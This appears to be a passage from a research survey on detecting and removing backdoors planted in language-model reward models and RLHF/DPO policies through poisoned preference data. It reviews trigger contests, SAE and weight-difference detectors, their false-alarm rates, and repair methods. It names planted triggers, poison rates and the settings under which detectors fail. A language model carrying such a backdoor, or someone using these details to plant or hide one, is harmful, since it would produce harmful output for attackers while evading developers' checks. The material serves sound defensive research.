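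Neither study used preference pairs. Rando and Tramèr's attack should behave differently, because a reward model trained only on triggered pairs with swapped labels would probably learn to prefer harmful answers in general, which an ordinary safety test would reveal. The greater risk is from preference data whose effect can't be seen in the text, for example if a model with a hidden trait writes the answers or supplies the labels. The policy would then learn when to show the trait from the contrast with the clean pairs in a normal dataset.

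## Can a tampered reward model be recognised from its activations?

If screening the preference data fails, as it did in most of the tests above, a developer can still inspect the reward model trained on that data. Anyone who downloads a reward model without its training pairs can do the same. A reward model is in one respect easier to inspect than a policy, because it outputs a single number.

### Where a reversed preference must appear

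Rando and Tramèr's reward models have the standard design, in which the score is a weighted sum of the last token's final activations, $h$:

$$r = w\cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Let $d$ be the activations for the safe answer minus those for the harmful one. The constant cancels, so the safe answer leads by a margin of $w\cdot d$. Let $d'$ be the same difference once the prompt contains the trigger. If the backdoor reverses the ranking, then $w\cdot d>0$ and $w\cdot d'<0$, and therefore

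$$w\cdot(d'-d) < -\,w\cdot d$$

To reverse the ranking, the trigger must shift the difference between the two answers along $w$ by more than the original margin. Suppose the safe answer scores 1.2 and the harmful one 0.4. If the trigger changes these scores to 0.5 and 1.1, the margin moves from 0.8 to −0.6, a shift of 1.4. Raising both scores by 3 would leave the ranking unchanged, so the trigger has to affect the two answers differently. Both new scores are ordinary values, so a detector that examined one answer at a time might miss the change.

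For classifiers, latent separability is only an assumption. Here, a successful attack must shift the activations along $w$, but this argument covers only one direction among thousands and sets no minimum change in the others. It also requires a single $w$. ArmoRM, one of the reward models that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines, combines 19 separate scores and weights them according to the prompt, so a trigger could reverse its ranking by changing only the weighting.

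### Why the shift is hard to use without the trigger

The shift exists only when the prompt contains the trigger. A defender who has triggered prompts can detect it by comparing scores, without looking at activations. Rando and Tramèr plotted each test pair's margin with the trigger against its margin without it. In clean reward models, the two margins rose together. As the poison rate increased, the correlation became more negative, because the trigger most strongly reversed the pairs the model had ranked with most confidence.

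Without triggered prompts, projecting the final activations onto the reward head's weight vector $w$ only reproduces the score. Negative margins are also common on honest data, since a clean 7B reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one in about 27% of pairs. The poisoned training pairs may not have negative margins, because a reward model that has learned the backdoor ranks their responses as the labels do.

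A defender could test possible triggers. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so adding each one to 50 pairs and scoring both answers would take 3.2 million runs of the reward model, which a company could afford. Testing every two-token trigger the same way would take about 100 billion runs.

### Reading the earlier layers

A defender can learn more from activations than from the score only by looking at earlier layers or at directions other than $w$. Nadaf's software applies $w$ to the residual stream after every layer to show how a preference develops. In Skywork, an 8B reward model with a single score, the margin reached half its final size after about 90% of the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached half after 64% to 78% of the layers, depending on the kind of pair.

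The final score is also an exact sum of contributions from the components of each layer, so a defender might look for a backdoor in the components that contribute most. Nadaf tested whether these components also have the largest effect on the score by replacing each component's activations with those from the other answer. On one pair in Skywork, a component of the last layer contributed 5.6 points, the most of any, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. Replacing those of its counterpart in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, though these averages are rough because they cover only three pairs per model. Nadaf did not examine any poisoned models, but the results suggest that a defender who studied only the largest contributions could see a reversed preference and miss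 where the trigger caused it.

### Features that track safety

Another approach is to translate the activations into something a person can read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics or behaviours. *SAFER* uses one to rank preference pairs by how strongly they teach safety:

1. Train a reward model on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then train an SAE with 16,384 features on its activations, taken three quarters of the way through the layers.
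2. Add up each feature's activation over all preferred answers ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and compute

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

where the constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values.

3. Have GPT-4o rate the features with the largest positive or negative $s_i$ for relevance to safety, and keep those with the top rating. This left 32 features.
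4. Score each answer by its safe features minus its unsafe ones, divided by its length. The score of a pair is the preferred answer's result minus the rejected one's.

One preference pair contains a request for a man's credit card details. The preferred answer refuses and the rejected one claims to supply them, which gives the pair a score of 5.88. Swapping the label would make the score negative.

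The researchers flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they did the same with random pairs and with pairs chosen by the difference in reward. The table gives the models' accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons.

| Labels flipped | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
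|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5%, random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.5%, by reward | 89.9 | 88.8 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| 0.5%, by safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, by reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5%, by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping about 510 pairs chosen by their features lowered safety accuracy by eight or nine points and left chat accuracy intact. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the pairs by reading their text instead, flipping its top 5% lowered the 1B model's safety accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the features held information that GPT-4o-mini did not get from the text.

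The researchers cleaned the original dataset by removing its lowest-scoring pairs. Removing 4% raised safety accuracy to 94.2% in the 1B model and 96.5% in the 3B model. Both gains were under two points, which is small given that flipping random labels also raised the 1B model's result by 0.9 points. But removing pairs based on features worked better than removing them at random in both models, at all five rates tested, from 2% to 10%.

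The researchers did not combine the two experiments to see whether removal would undo the flips. It might, because flipping a pair with one of the highest scores gives it one of the lowest. Even so, the developer would have to assume in advance that the attacker is targeting safety, and pairs that promote a company or favour long answers might not affect the 32 features. A low score also does not mean that a label is false. In another pair, the user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred answer gives writing advice, the rejected one refuses, and the score is −1.39. Removing many such pairs could make a model refuse harmless requests.

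A developer could look for preference pairs that are unusual in any way, not only in safety. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measures how far a pair's representation in a reward model lies from the centre of each of several known kinds of preference. Some pairs from an ordinary dataset were far from every centre, so distance alone would raise false alarms.

### A direct test on a poisoned reward model

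Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models for others to study. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) appears to be the only published test of backdoor detection inside one of their reward models. It uses the 7B model trained with 10% of its data poisoned, which ranked 73.9% of the Anthropic test pairs correctly. Adding "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of these rankings, which gave the experiment 1,580 pairs.

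The researchers passed activations from layer 12 through an SAE, averaged each feature over the answer's tokens, and took the absolute difference between the two answers' averages. They then trained a small neural network on 70% of the data to distinguish triggered pairs from ordinary ones, and tested it on the rest.

| What the detector reads | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 92.7% | 0.982 |
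| Raw activations | 54.3% | 0.611 |
| Raw activations, linear detector | 53.3% | 0.593 |
| Main directions of variation in the raw activations | 34.5% | 0.327 |

On a set of factual questions the gap was smaller, with an accuracy of 99.3% for SAE features and 88.7% for raw activations.

The comparison probably understates what raw activations can reveal. The absolute difference discards signs, and a reversed preference is a change of sign along $w$. Discarding signs does mean that the detector does not need to know which answer is better. Judging by Nadaf's results on other models, most of the preference may also form after layer 12 of 32. The result in the last row of the table is well below chance, which suggests a problem with the random split. If the ordinary version of a pair was in the training data and the triggered version was in the test data, a detector that had memorised the pair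 would give the wrong answer.

A larger limitation is that the same trigger word, "SUDO", appeared in both the detector's training examples and its test. The researchers did not test a new backdoor trigger, but they did try unfamiliar examples of two other manipulations on a clean Skywork model. One adds phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. With new phrases, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. The other rewords both answers without changing their meaning. When a different language model did the rewording, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%.

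*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also gives no false positive rate. If that rate equalled the detector's miss rate, the detector would flag about 7% of clean pairs. With 0.5% of the 42,537 Anthropic training pairs poisoned, it would then flag 197 of the 212 triggered pairs and about 3,090 clean ones, even with the trigger known.

The experiment gives better evidence about where the backdoor is. The researchers suppressed the 200 SAE features that the trigger raised most, about 1% of the total. This restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the triggered test pairs and kept 95.6% of the ordinary ones correct. Suppressing 200 random features restored the correct ranking in only 14.1% of the triggered pairs. The trigger therefore works largely through a small set of features, though the researchers again needed triggered examples to find them.

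Rewording answers or adding phrases to them exploits weaknesses that a reward model can have without any poisoning. The poisoned model was the least affected. Rewording reversed 31% of its correct rankings on the Anthropic pairs, compared with 38% to 53% in three reward models with no planted backdoor. Added phrases reversed 27%, compared with 33% to 76% in the other three. Detectors trained on those three models recognised the manipulated pairs with 92% to 96% accuracy. An alarm from such a detector shows that someone has manipulated an input or that the reward model is fragile, and neither is a sign of poisoned training data.

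Detection without a known trigger has made more progress on policies than on reward models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to imitate a suspect one on ordinary prompts and looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The paper does not try this method on reward models.

### What DPO leaves to inspect

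After DPO, a defender has only the implicit reward to examine, and someone who downloads the policy may not have the frozen reference model needed to compute it.

The implicit reward has no equivalent of $w$ for whole answers. For two possible next tokens $a$ and $b$ after the same text, the policy's preference is still linear in its final activations:

$$\log\pi(a)-\log\pi(b)=(u_a-u_b)\cdot h$$

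Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the weights that the policy's last step assigns to the two tokens. But once the answers diverge, every token has its own activations and set of alternatives. The implicit reward of a 100-token answer depends on 100 sets of final activations in each of two models. A trigger that reverses the preference must change their combined effect, but it can spread the change over many tokens.

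The reversal does appear in the implicit reward. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested five policies with planted triggers. For each prompt, they compared the implicit rewards of a harmless and a harmful answer, calculated from output probabilities without using activations. The harmful answer had the higher reward on about 20% of prompts without a trigger, 40% with the other policies' triggers, and 99% with the policy's own trigger. The method works for any policy fine-tuned from a known reference model, including one trained with PPO.

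The contrast is large, but the test depends on knowing the trigger. Xie and colleagues added each policy's trigger to the prompt and also used it to make that policy write the harmful answers. A policy is likely to favour answers it wrote under the same conditions, so a defender with harmful answers from another source might see a smaller contrast. One policy also favoured the harmful answer on more than half the prompts when given some of the wrong triggers.

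Checking which of two answers a policy prefers can still reveal poisoning that is less clear in the text it generates. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs rewarded a negative attitude towards AI. After training, one model preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% of these pairs, up from 6.5%, and another did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%, but the attack had only limited success on new prompts. A defender could use such comparisons to test for a suspected bias, but would first have to guess the bias and write pairs that express it.

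## Can a hidden trigger be caught in a policy trained on poisoned feedback?

The finished policy is the last place to look for tampering that went unnoticed in the preference data and the reward model. The evidence is more direct for policies than for preference pairs or reward models, because several research groups have tested their methods on the same five policies, all backdoored through poisoned PPO. The best detector caught almost every prompt that contained a trigger, but it flags the backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, and it requires the model's weights from before fine-tuning.

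### Five policies and a contest to find their triggers

For a contest at a security conference, Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five policies from Llama-2 7B with the method of Rando and Tramèr, each with a different trigger at the end of the poisoned prompts. They poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate at which that attack had begun to work, to make sure every backdoor was strong. Haselhorst and colleagues later described two of these policies as DPO-poisoned, but the original method uses PPO.

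Entrants received the policies, a set of preference pairs and a clean reward model. For each policy, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the policy's answers as harmful as possible. The table gives the average reward of the answers, so lower numbers mean more harmful answers.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | Most harmful entry | Closest string to the trigger |
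|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | Nothing similar |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Many of the same characters |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | broL4bbIll |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | ILoveAppleJuice |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | GlobalWarmingIsReal |

The two best of the 12 valid entries started from the policies' embedding tables, which hold each token's vector before the first layer. Training changes a token's vector when the token appears, so the vectors for the tokens of a trigger that appears in a quarter of the prompts should move unusually far.

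The winning team, TML, measured the distance between each token's vector in one policy and the same token's vector in each of the other four. It kept only tokens whose distances were among the 1,000 largest in all four comparisons. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the policies and 480 for the one with "CalatheaOrnata". With 62 candidates there are about 900 million possible five-token strings, compared with $3\times10^{22}$ for the whole vocabulary. TML then randomly changed one token at a time and kept every change that lowered the reward.

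Krystof Mitka, who came second, found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark. For the second trigger, the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out in the embedding table, and Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing". The organisers had announced that some triggers were readable English, which made such guesses easier.

These comparisons work well because the five policies are nearly identical except for their triggers. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several such models. Comparing a policy with its base model would be more realistic, but it would also pick up tokens that moved for ordinary reasons during fine-tuning.

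A string that makes a policy harmful may also have nothing to do with the planted trigger, so finding one is weak evidence that anyone tampered with the feedback. On the "ILoveAppleJuice" policy, TML found a string that was more harmful than the trigger and shared no token with it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, reports the same problem. Three gradient-based searches for harmful prompts never recovered the planted trigger and instead found general jailbreaks. Ranking candidate strings by attack success rate did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, so the main difficulty is getting the trigger onto the list of candidates.

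### What the activations of one policy reveal

Contest entrants had to find the trigger itself, but a defender may only need to recognise prompts that contain it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested how well standard activation methods do this on the policy with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". They took 313 harmful prompts from a standard test set and had GPT-4.1 write a similar but harmless version of each. For every prompt, they recorded the residual stream after each of the 32 layers just before the policy began its answer, a total of 131,072 numbers.

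They first computed the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The triggered prompts separated from the rest when the data included all 313 harmful prompts with the trigger added, but not when it included only 10 of them. Using only 10 reduced the triggered share of the data from a third to 1.6%, which by the variance formula given earlier cuts the trigger's contribution to the variance to about a fourteenth of what it was. In public use, triggered prompts would probably make up far less than 1.6% of a model's inputs.

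Zhong and Raghunathan also built probes that need no triggered examples, by subtracting the activations for one instruction from those for a contrasting one. In one pair, the first instruction asked for cheerful words and the second for curse words. In another pair, the first asked for something the model usually says and the second for something it usually doesn't. These probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but could not fully separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones.

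The policy usually begins its answer to a harmful prompt with "Sorry". If the prompt also contains the trigger, the policy often begins with "Sure", as it does for harmless prompts. Its first-token probabilities for harmless prompts were much closer to those for triggered harmful prompts than to those for untriggered ones. A detector that looks for signs of harm could therefore miss the backdoor when the trigger works.

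### How WeightWatch works

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, WeightWatch, uses the weights to decide which activations to monitor:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights. In each layer, do this for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

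2. Decompose each difference into its singular vectors:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term responds to inputs along a direction $v_i$ and writes along a direction $u_i$, with a strength of $\sigma_i$.

3. Keep the 20 directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix. This gives 40 directions per layer.
4. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the smallest and largest cosine similarity between it and any token's activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1. Users' tokens and the model's own tokens have separate ranges.
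5. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

Suppose the cosine similarity with one direction stays between −0.08 and 0.11 in all the ordinary conversations. A prompt in which one token reaches 0.30 would raise an alarm, even if the prompt looked normal along every other direction.

Why should a trigger have a direction of its own? Zhong and Raghunathan consider a simple case in which training repeats a single input $v$. If $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the total change is

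$$\Delta W=-\eta\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)v^{\top}$$

If a weight matrix received the same input activation vector at every training step, its total change would have only one singular vector on each side, however long the training lasted. Real training mixes thousands of inputs, but about 10,500 of the 42,000 training prompts for each policy contained the same trigger. If the trigger produced similar activations each time, its effects on the weights would add up in much the same way.

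In the case study, one of these directions clearly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones, both harmful and harmless. It was the twelfth-largest direction from an attention matrix in an early layer. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have no reason to choose it, so WeightWatch monitors all the directions from all but the last three layers, a total of 1,160 for Llama-2 7B.

### Results on the five policies

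Zhong and Raghunathan recorded normal ranges from about 45,000 conversations in two public collections, WildChat and UltraChat, and tested for false positives on another 5,000. They then added each policy's trigger to the 313 harmful prompts. The table compares WeightWatch's recall with that of two other detectors and gives the false positive rate in the heading.

| Trigger | WeightWatch (under 2%) | Activation difference (2%) | BEAT (2%) | BEAT (10%) |
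|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| Digits and punctuation | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| SpyL4bb | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

WeightWatch missed four of 1,565 prompts before the policy began to answer, and it caught one of those four during the answer. Its false positive rate on ordinary conversations averaged 0.70%, well below the limit in the table.

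#### Measuring the size of the difference

The activation-difference baseline runs each prompt through the base model and the policy, subtracts one set of middle-layer activations from the other, and flags the prompt if the difference is unusually large. It almost matched WeightWatch on two policies and failed badly on two others.

The baseline's main problem is that fine-tuning changed more than the response to the trigger. The baseline flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts without the trigger, because safety training had also changed how the policies process them. On three policies, it flagged these prompts more often than the triggered ones. A trigger that switches off refusals may even bring the policy's activations closer to the base model's. WeightWatch measures each direction separately, so it doesn't add these changes together.

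The baseline was a fairly crude test that used one layer, one token and a single number per prompt. A more refined version might better separate safety training from the backdoor. WeightWatch's published false positive rates cover ordinary chats and exam questions but not the 313 harmful prompts without a trigger, which would have been the most direct comparison.

#### Testing for a missing refusal

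*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a method that detects triggers from the policy's outputs rather than its internals. BEAT places a user's input after a harmful request that the policy reliably refuses, samples the first ten words of ten answers, and measures how much they differ in meaning from the answers to the request alone. If the input contains a trigger, the policy stops refusing and the answers change.

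In their own tests on the same five policies, Yi and colleagues reported 100% recall at a 5% false positive rate, with an AUROC of at least 0.991 on each. Zhong and Raghunathan's stricter threshold can't fully explain why their results were so much worse, because BEAT also did poorly on most of the policies at a 10% false positive rate.

The results differ mainly because of the clean prompts. Yi and colleagues used 100 short harmless prompts, along with harmful ones that lacked the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan used varied conversations that included jailbreak attempts and instructions about other text, such as a request to summarise "the passage above". When that request follows BEAT's harmful request, the model writes a harmless summary instead of refusing, and BEAT raises a false alarm. Avoiding such false alarms requires a threshold so high that most triggers fall below it. BEAT's results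 therefore depend heavily on what the model's users normally write.

Yi and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that reads only the text and looks for words that are unlikely according to a small language model. On one set of harmful requests, at the same 5% false positive rate, it caught every prompt with the digits and punctuation and 97% of those with "SpyL4bb", but only 9% of those with "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Some of the five triggers are therefore odd enough to find without inspecting the model's internals, at least in short prompts. "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" is a better test of what internal inspection can add, because the text filter mostly missed it.

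### How many false alarms would it raise?

Even a false positive rate below 1% can produce many false alarms on a popular chat service, which handles many millions of prompts. The table applies WeightWatch's measured rates to one million clean prompts.

| Type of prompt | False positive rate | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations like those used to set the ranges, average of five policies | 0.70% | 7,000 |
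| Chats from another public collection, four policies | 0.7% to 1.3% | 7,000 to 13,000 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, average of five policies | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| Any prompts, at the 2% limit in the comparison | 2% | 20,000 |

If ten prompts in a million contained the trigger, WeightWatch would probably flag all ten, along with about 7,000 others. Only about one in 700 flagged prompts would contain the trigger, and reading them all at one minute each would take 117 hours. For half the flagged prompts to contain the trigger, it would have to appear in about 0.7% of all prompts.

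The service could instead refuse flagged prompts automatically, but it would wrongly refuse about one ordinary prompt in 140. Zhong and Raghunathan also describe a milder response, in which the software removes the activations' component along the direction that caused the flag and lets the model continue. They tested this on models trained to forget certain subjects. In one model, scores on a general knowledge test were almost unchanged, even with an 8.5% false positive rate.

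More data would reduce the number of alarms. For one direction, the chance that a new clean prompt sets a record high or low among $n$ similar prompts is $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For 1,160 directions and 45,000 prompts, this gives an expected rate of about 5%, or 10% if users' and the model's tokens are counted separately. The measured rate is much lower, probably because one unusual prompt tends to break several records at once and because of the 0.01 margin. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the rate does fall roughly in proportion to $1/n$ on another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

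If the same happened on the five policies and WeightWatch kept widening its ranges as it ran, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms over the next million prompts instead of 7,000. But the first triggered prompt would widen the ranges too, and later ones could then pass unnoticed. The recall figures therefore apply to the first use of a trigger. To catch later uses, an operator would have to keep the ranges fixed and accept more false alarms, or check each flagged prompt before adding it to the ranges.

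### What the results depend on

#### The base model

WeightWatch needs the model's weights from before fine-tuning. All five policies come from the public Llama-2 7B, but someone who downloads a model may not know which base model it came from. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking the directions from the policies' own weights, without subtracting the base model's. At a false positive rate of about 10%, this caught every triggered prompt on two policies. On two others it caught fewer than half, even counting alarms during the answer, and on the "CalatheaOrnata" policy it caught 7%, no better than random flagging.

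The imitation method of Haselhorst and colleagues needs a clean public model for comparison, but it doesn't have to be the policy's own base model. They tested the method on the policies with the triggers "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The policies differed from their imitations by 28 and 34 standard deviations more on prompts with the trigger than on ordinary prompts. For related prompts without the trigger, the increase was about 7 and 6 standard deviations.

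They also ranked 518 groups of prompts by how strongly the two models differed. The ranking scored 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect and random orders averaged 0.31. These scores measure how well the method directs an investigator to suspicious subjects. They don't give recall or a false positive rate for individual prompts, so they can't be compared directly with WeightWatch's results.

#### Someone using the trigger

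WeightWatch cannot show that a policy is clean before release. If the test conversations don't contain the trigger, nothing unusual happens along its direction. If they do, the recorded range may already include the trigger's effect. Zhong and Raghunathan had this second problem with a model backdoored through supervised fine-tuning, whose triggers included the common words "2024" and "OpenAI". WeightWatch flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the answer and 67% after it.

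A defender can try to read the directions instead of waiting for a suspicious prompt. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate weight differences into lists of words that might name the trigger or the planted behaviour. They built new backdoored models instead of using the five policies. For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

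One method ranks words by how strongly fine-tuning has trained the model's weights to respond to them. It put the trigger first or second in models where the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, which had no backdoor, because fine-tuning had taught them to recognise the string without teaching them to misbehave.

The five policies have no such controls, so it is unclear whether WeightWatch responds to the backdoor or just to an unusual string that was frequent in training. The difference matters little to an operator who wants to stop triggered prompts, but someone who wants to know whether annotators poisoned the feedback would still have to test how the flagged text changes the policy's answers.

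#### A single attack recipe

The five policies have different triggers, but each trigger is a fixed string at the end of the prompt, and the policies share a base model, dataset, training method and goal. They are therefore more like five variations on one attack than five independent tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also uses the "CalatheaOrnata" policy, so results from several research projects may depend on the same models.

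The 25% poison rate probably makes detection easier. At 5%, the rate that Rando and Tramèr found sufficient, about 2,100 training prompts would contain the trigger instead of 10,500. The backdoor might still work but change the weights less, perhaps too little to appear among the 20 largest directions of any matrix. Rando and colleagues list the effect of the poison rate on detection as a question for future research, and it remains open after the experiments on these policies.

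Triggers defined by meaning are harder to catch. *GREAT* (2025) describes an attack on RLHF in which the policy gives harmful answers whenever a request combines violent intent with anger. Such requests can be worded in many ways, and the normal range for a public chat service would probably include some of them. We can infer little about detecting this attack from the search for unusual tokens or the recall figures for fixed strings.

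### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

A developer who cannot find the trigger may still be able to make it harmless. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, compared the ninth-layer activations of several backdoored models with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction. Their method imitates this shift without knowing the trigger, in two alternating steps:

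1. Search for a single change to the activations of the last five tokens that makes the policy begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure".
2. Train the policy to refuse those requests even with this change in place, while also training it on ordinary conversations to preserve its usefulness.

The method was tested on two of the five policies with 120 harmful requests that were not used in training. GPT-4 judged whether each attack succeeded.

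| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 95.0% | 0.8% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 91.7% | 0.8% | 3.92 | 4.17 |

The policies became safer and more helpful, but they started out weak, so this may not happen with a better model. The developer also has to know what kind of behaviour to remove. Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may work less well if the attacker wants something quite different from general harm, such as links to a particular website.

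The change found in the first step does not show that a model was poisoned, because a clean model could well have a similar one. Zeng and colleagues relate it to earlier findings that consistent changes in activations can switch a model between complying and refusing. They recommend the procedure for any model, with or without a backdoor.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a test of a similar approach on all five policies. The researchers retrained each policy with DPO on clean preference data, with and without harmful changes to the activations in four layers. In one version, they also added approximate triggers that the contest's third-placed team had found. The table gives that version's average reward for answers to prompts with the real trigger.

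| Trigger | DPO alone | DPO with changed activations |
|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| Digits and punctuation | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −4.4 | 3.0 |

More training on honest preferences therefore does not reliably remove the backdoor, even when the developer has a rough idea of the trigger. Changing the activations helped in every case, but on the "ILoveAppleJuice" policy the reward remained well below the 4.1 for prompts without the trigger. Neither method identifies the source of the poisoned data, so a developer who applied them routinely could release a safer policy and keep buying labels from the person who planted the backdoor.

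## Do detectors built on other backdoors carry over to preference poisoning?

Researchers have tested few detectors besides WeightWatch on policies backdoored through poisoned feedback. They usually plant backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the attacker's answers, or by editing the weights directly. Whether a detector developed on such models would work on a policy trained on poisoned feedback depends on what it assumes about the backdoor.

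### What preference training could change

There is good reason to expect detectors to carry over. A chat model that refuses harmful requests can usually still answer them, so a trigger only has to switch off the refusal. The trigger may do this through features the model already uses for refusing and complying, whichever training method the attacker exploits. Zeng and colleagues found consistent shifts in activations in several backdoored models, which fits this account.

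The opposing argument is that preference training only reweights answers the policy can already produce, so it may change the model's internals less than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the attacker's answer, however unlikely it was at first. With PPO or DPO, the optimal policy multiplies the frozen reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward.

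How small the changes are depends on the size of the reward. Suppose the frozen copy complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the trigger gives compliance a reward advantage of 0.5, the odds of compliance rise by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148, and the policy complies 1.5% of the time. With an advantage of 1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000 and the policy complies 69% of the time. The argument that the changes are small therefore applies mainly to backdoors that rarely work.

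An attacker who runs the training can remove the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, but one who can only tamper with the preference data cannot. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning attack that drops this penalty because jailbreak backdoors often need large shifts on triggered prompts.

A policy can also learn the attacker's preference without acting on it much. In the DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, both models learned the attacker's preference, but on new prompts about AI the share of negative answers rose only from 1% to 30% in Pythia 2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5 7B, possibly because DPO widens the gap between two answers without directly making the preferred one likely. A detector that looks for signs of the planted behaviour would find little in most of Qwen's answers.

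### Do different backdoors share features?

If triggers work through existing features, backdoors with different triggers and goals should share some features. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such shared features in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They planted one backdoor by weight editing and the rest by supervised fine-tuning.

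They chose the features using three backdoors in Qwen3 8B. One unlocked harmful answers, one made the model useless without a password, and one produced the phrase "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". For each, they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and the backdoored model, passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, and computed the average change in every feature:

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}-z_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

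Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors. With about 65,000 features, this much overlap would almost never occur by chance. However, the same features could recur if fine-tuning of any kind tends to shift them.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested whether the features control the behaviour. They subtracted a feature's direction from the activations on triggered prompts to see whether the attack stopped, and added it on clean prompts to see whether the behaviour appeared without the trigger. The table gives the results for three of the five features.

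| Backdoor | Fall in attack success, feature 33881 suppressed | Fall in attack success, feature 25828 suppressed | Behaviour on clean prompts, feature 3459 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (used to choose features) | 98% | 89% | 58% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" (used to choose features) | 8% | 97% | 1% |
| Password lock (used to choose features) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 44% | 100% | 1% |
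| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuning | 96% | 0% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment label, weight editing | 42% | 5% | 10% |

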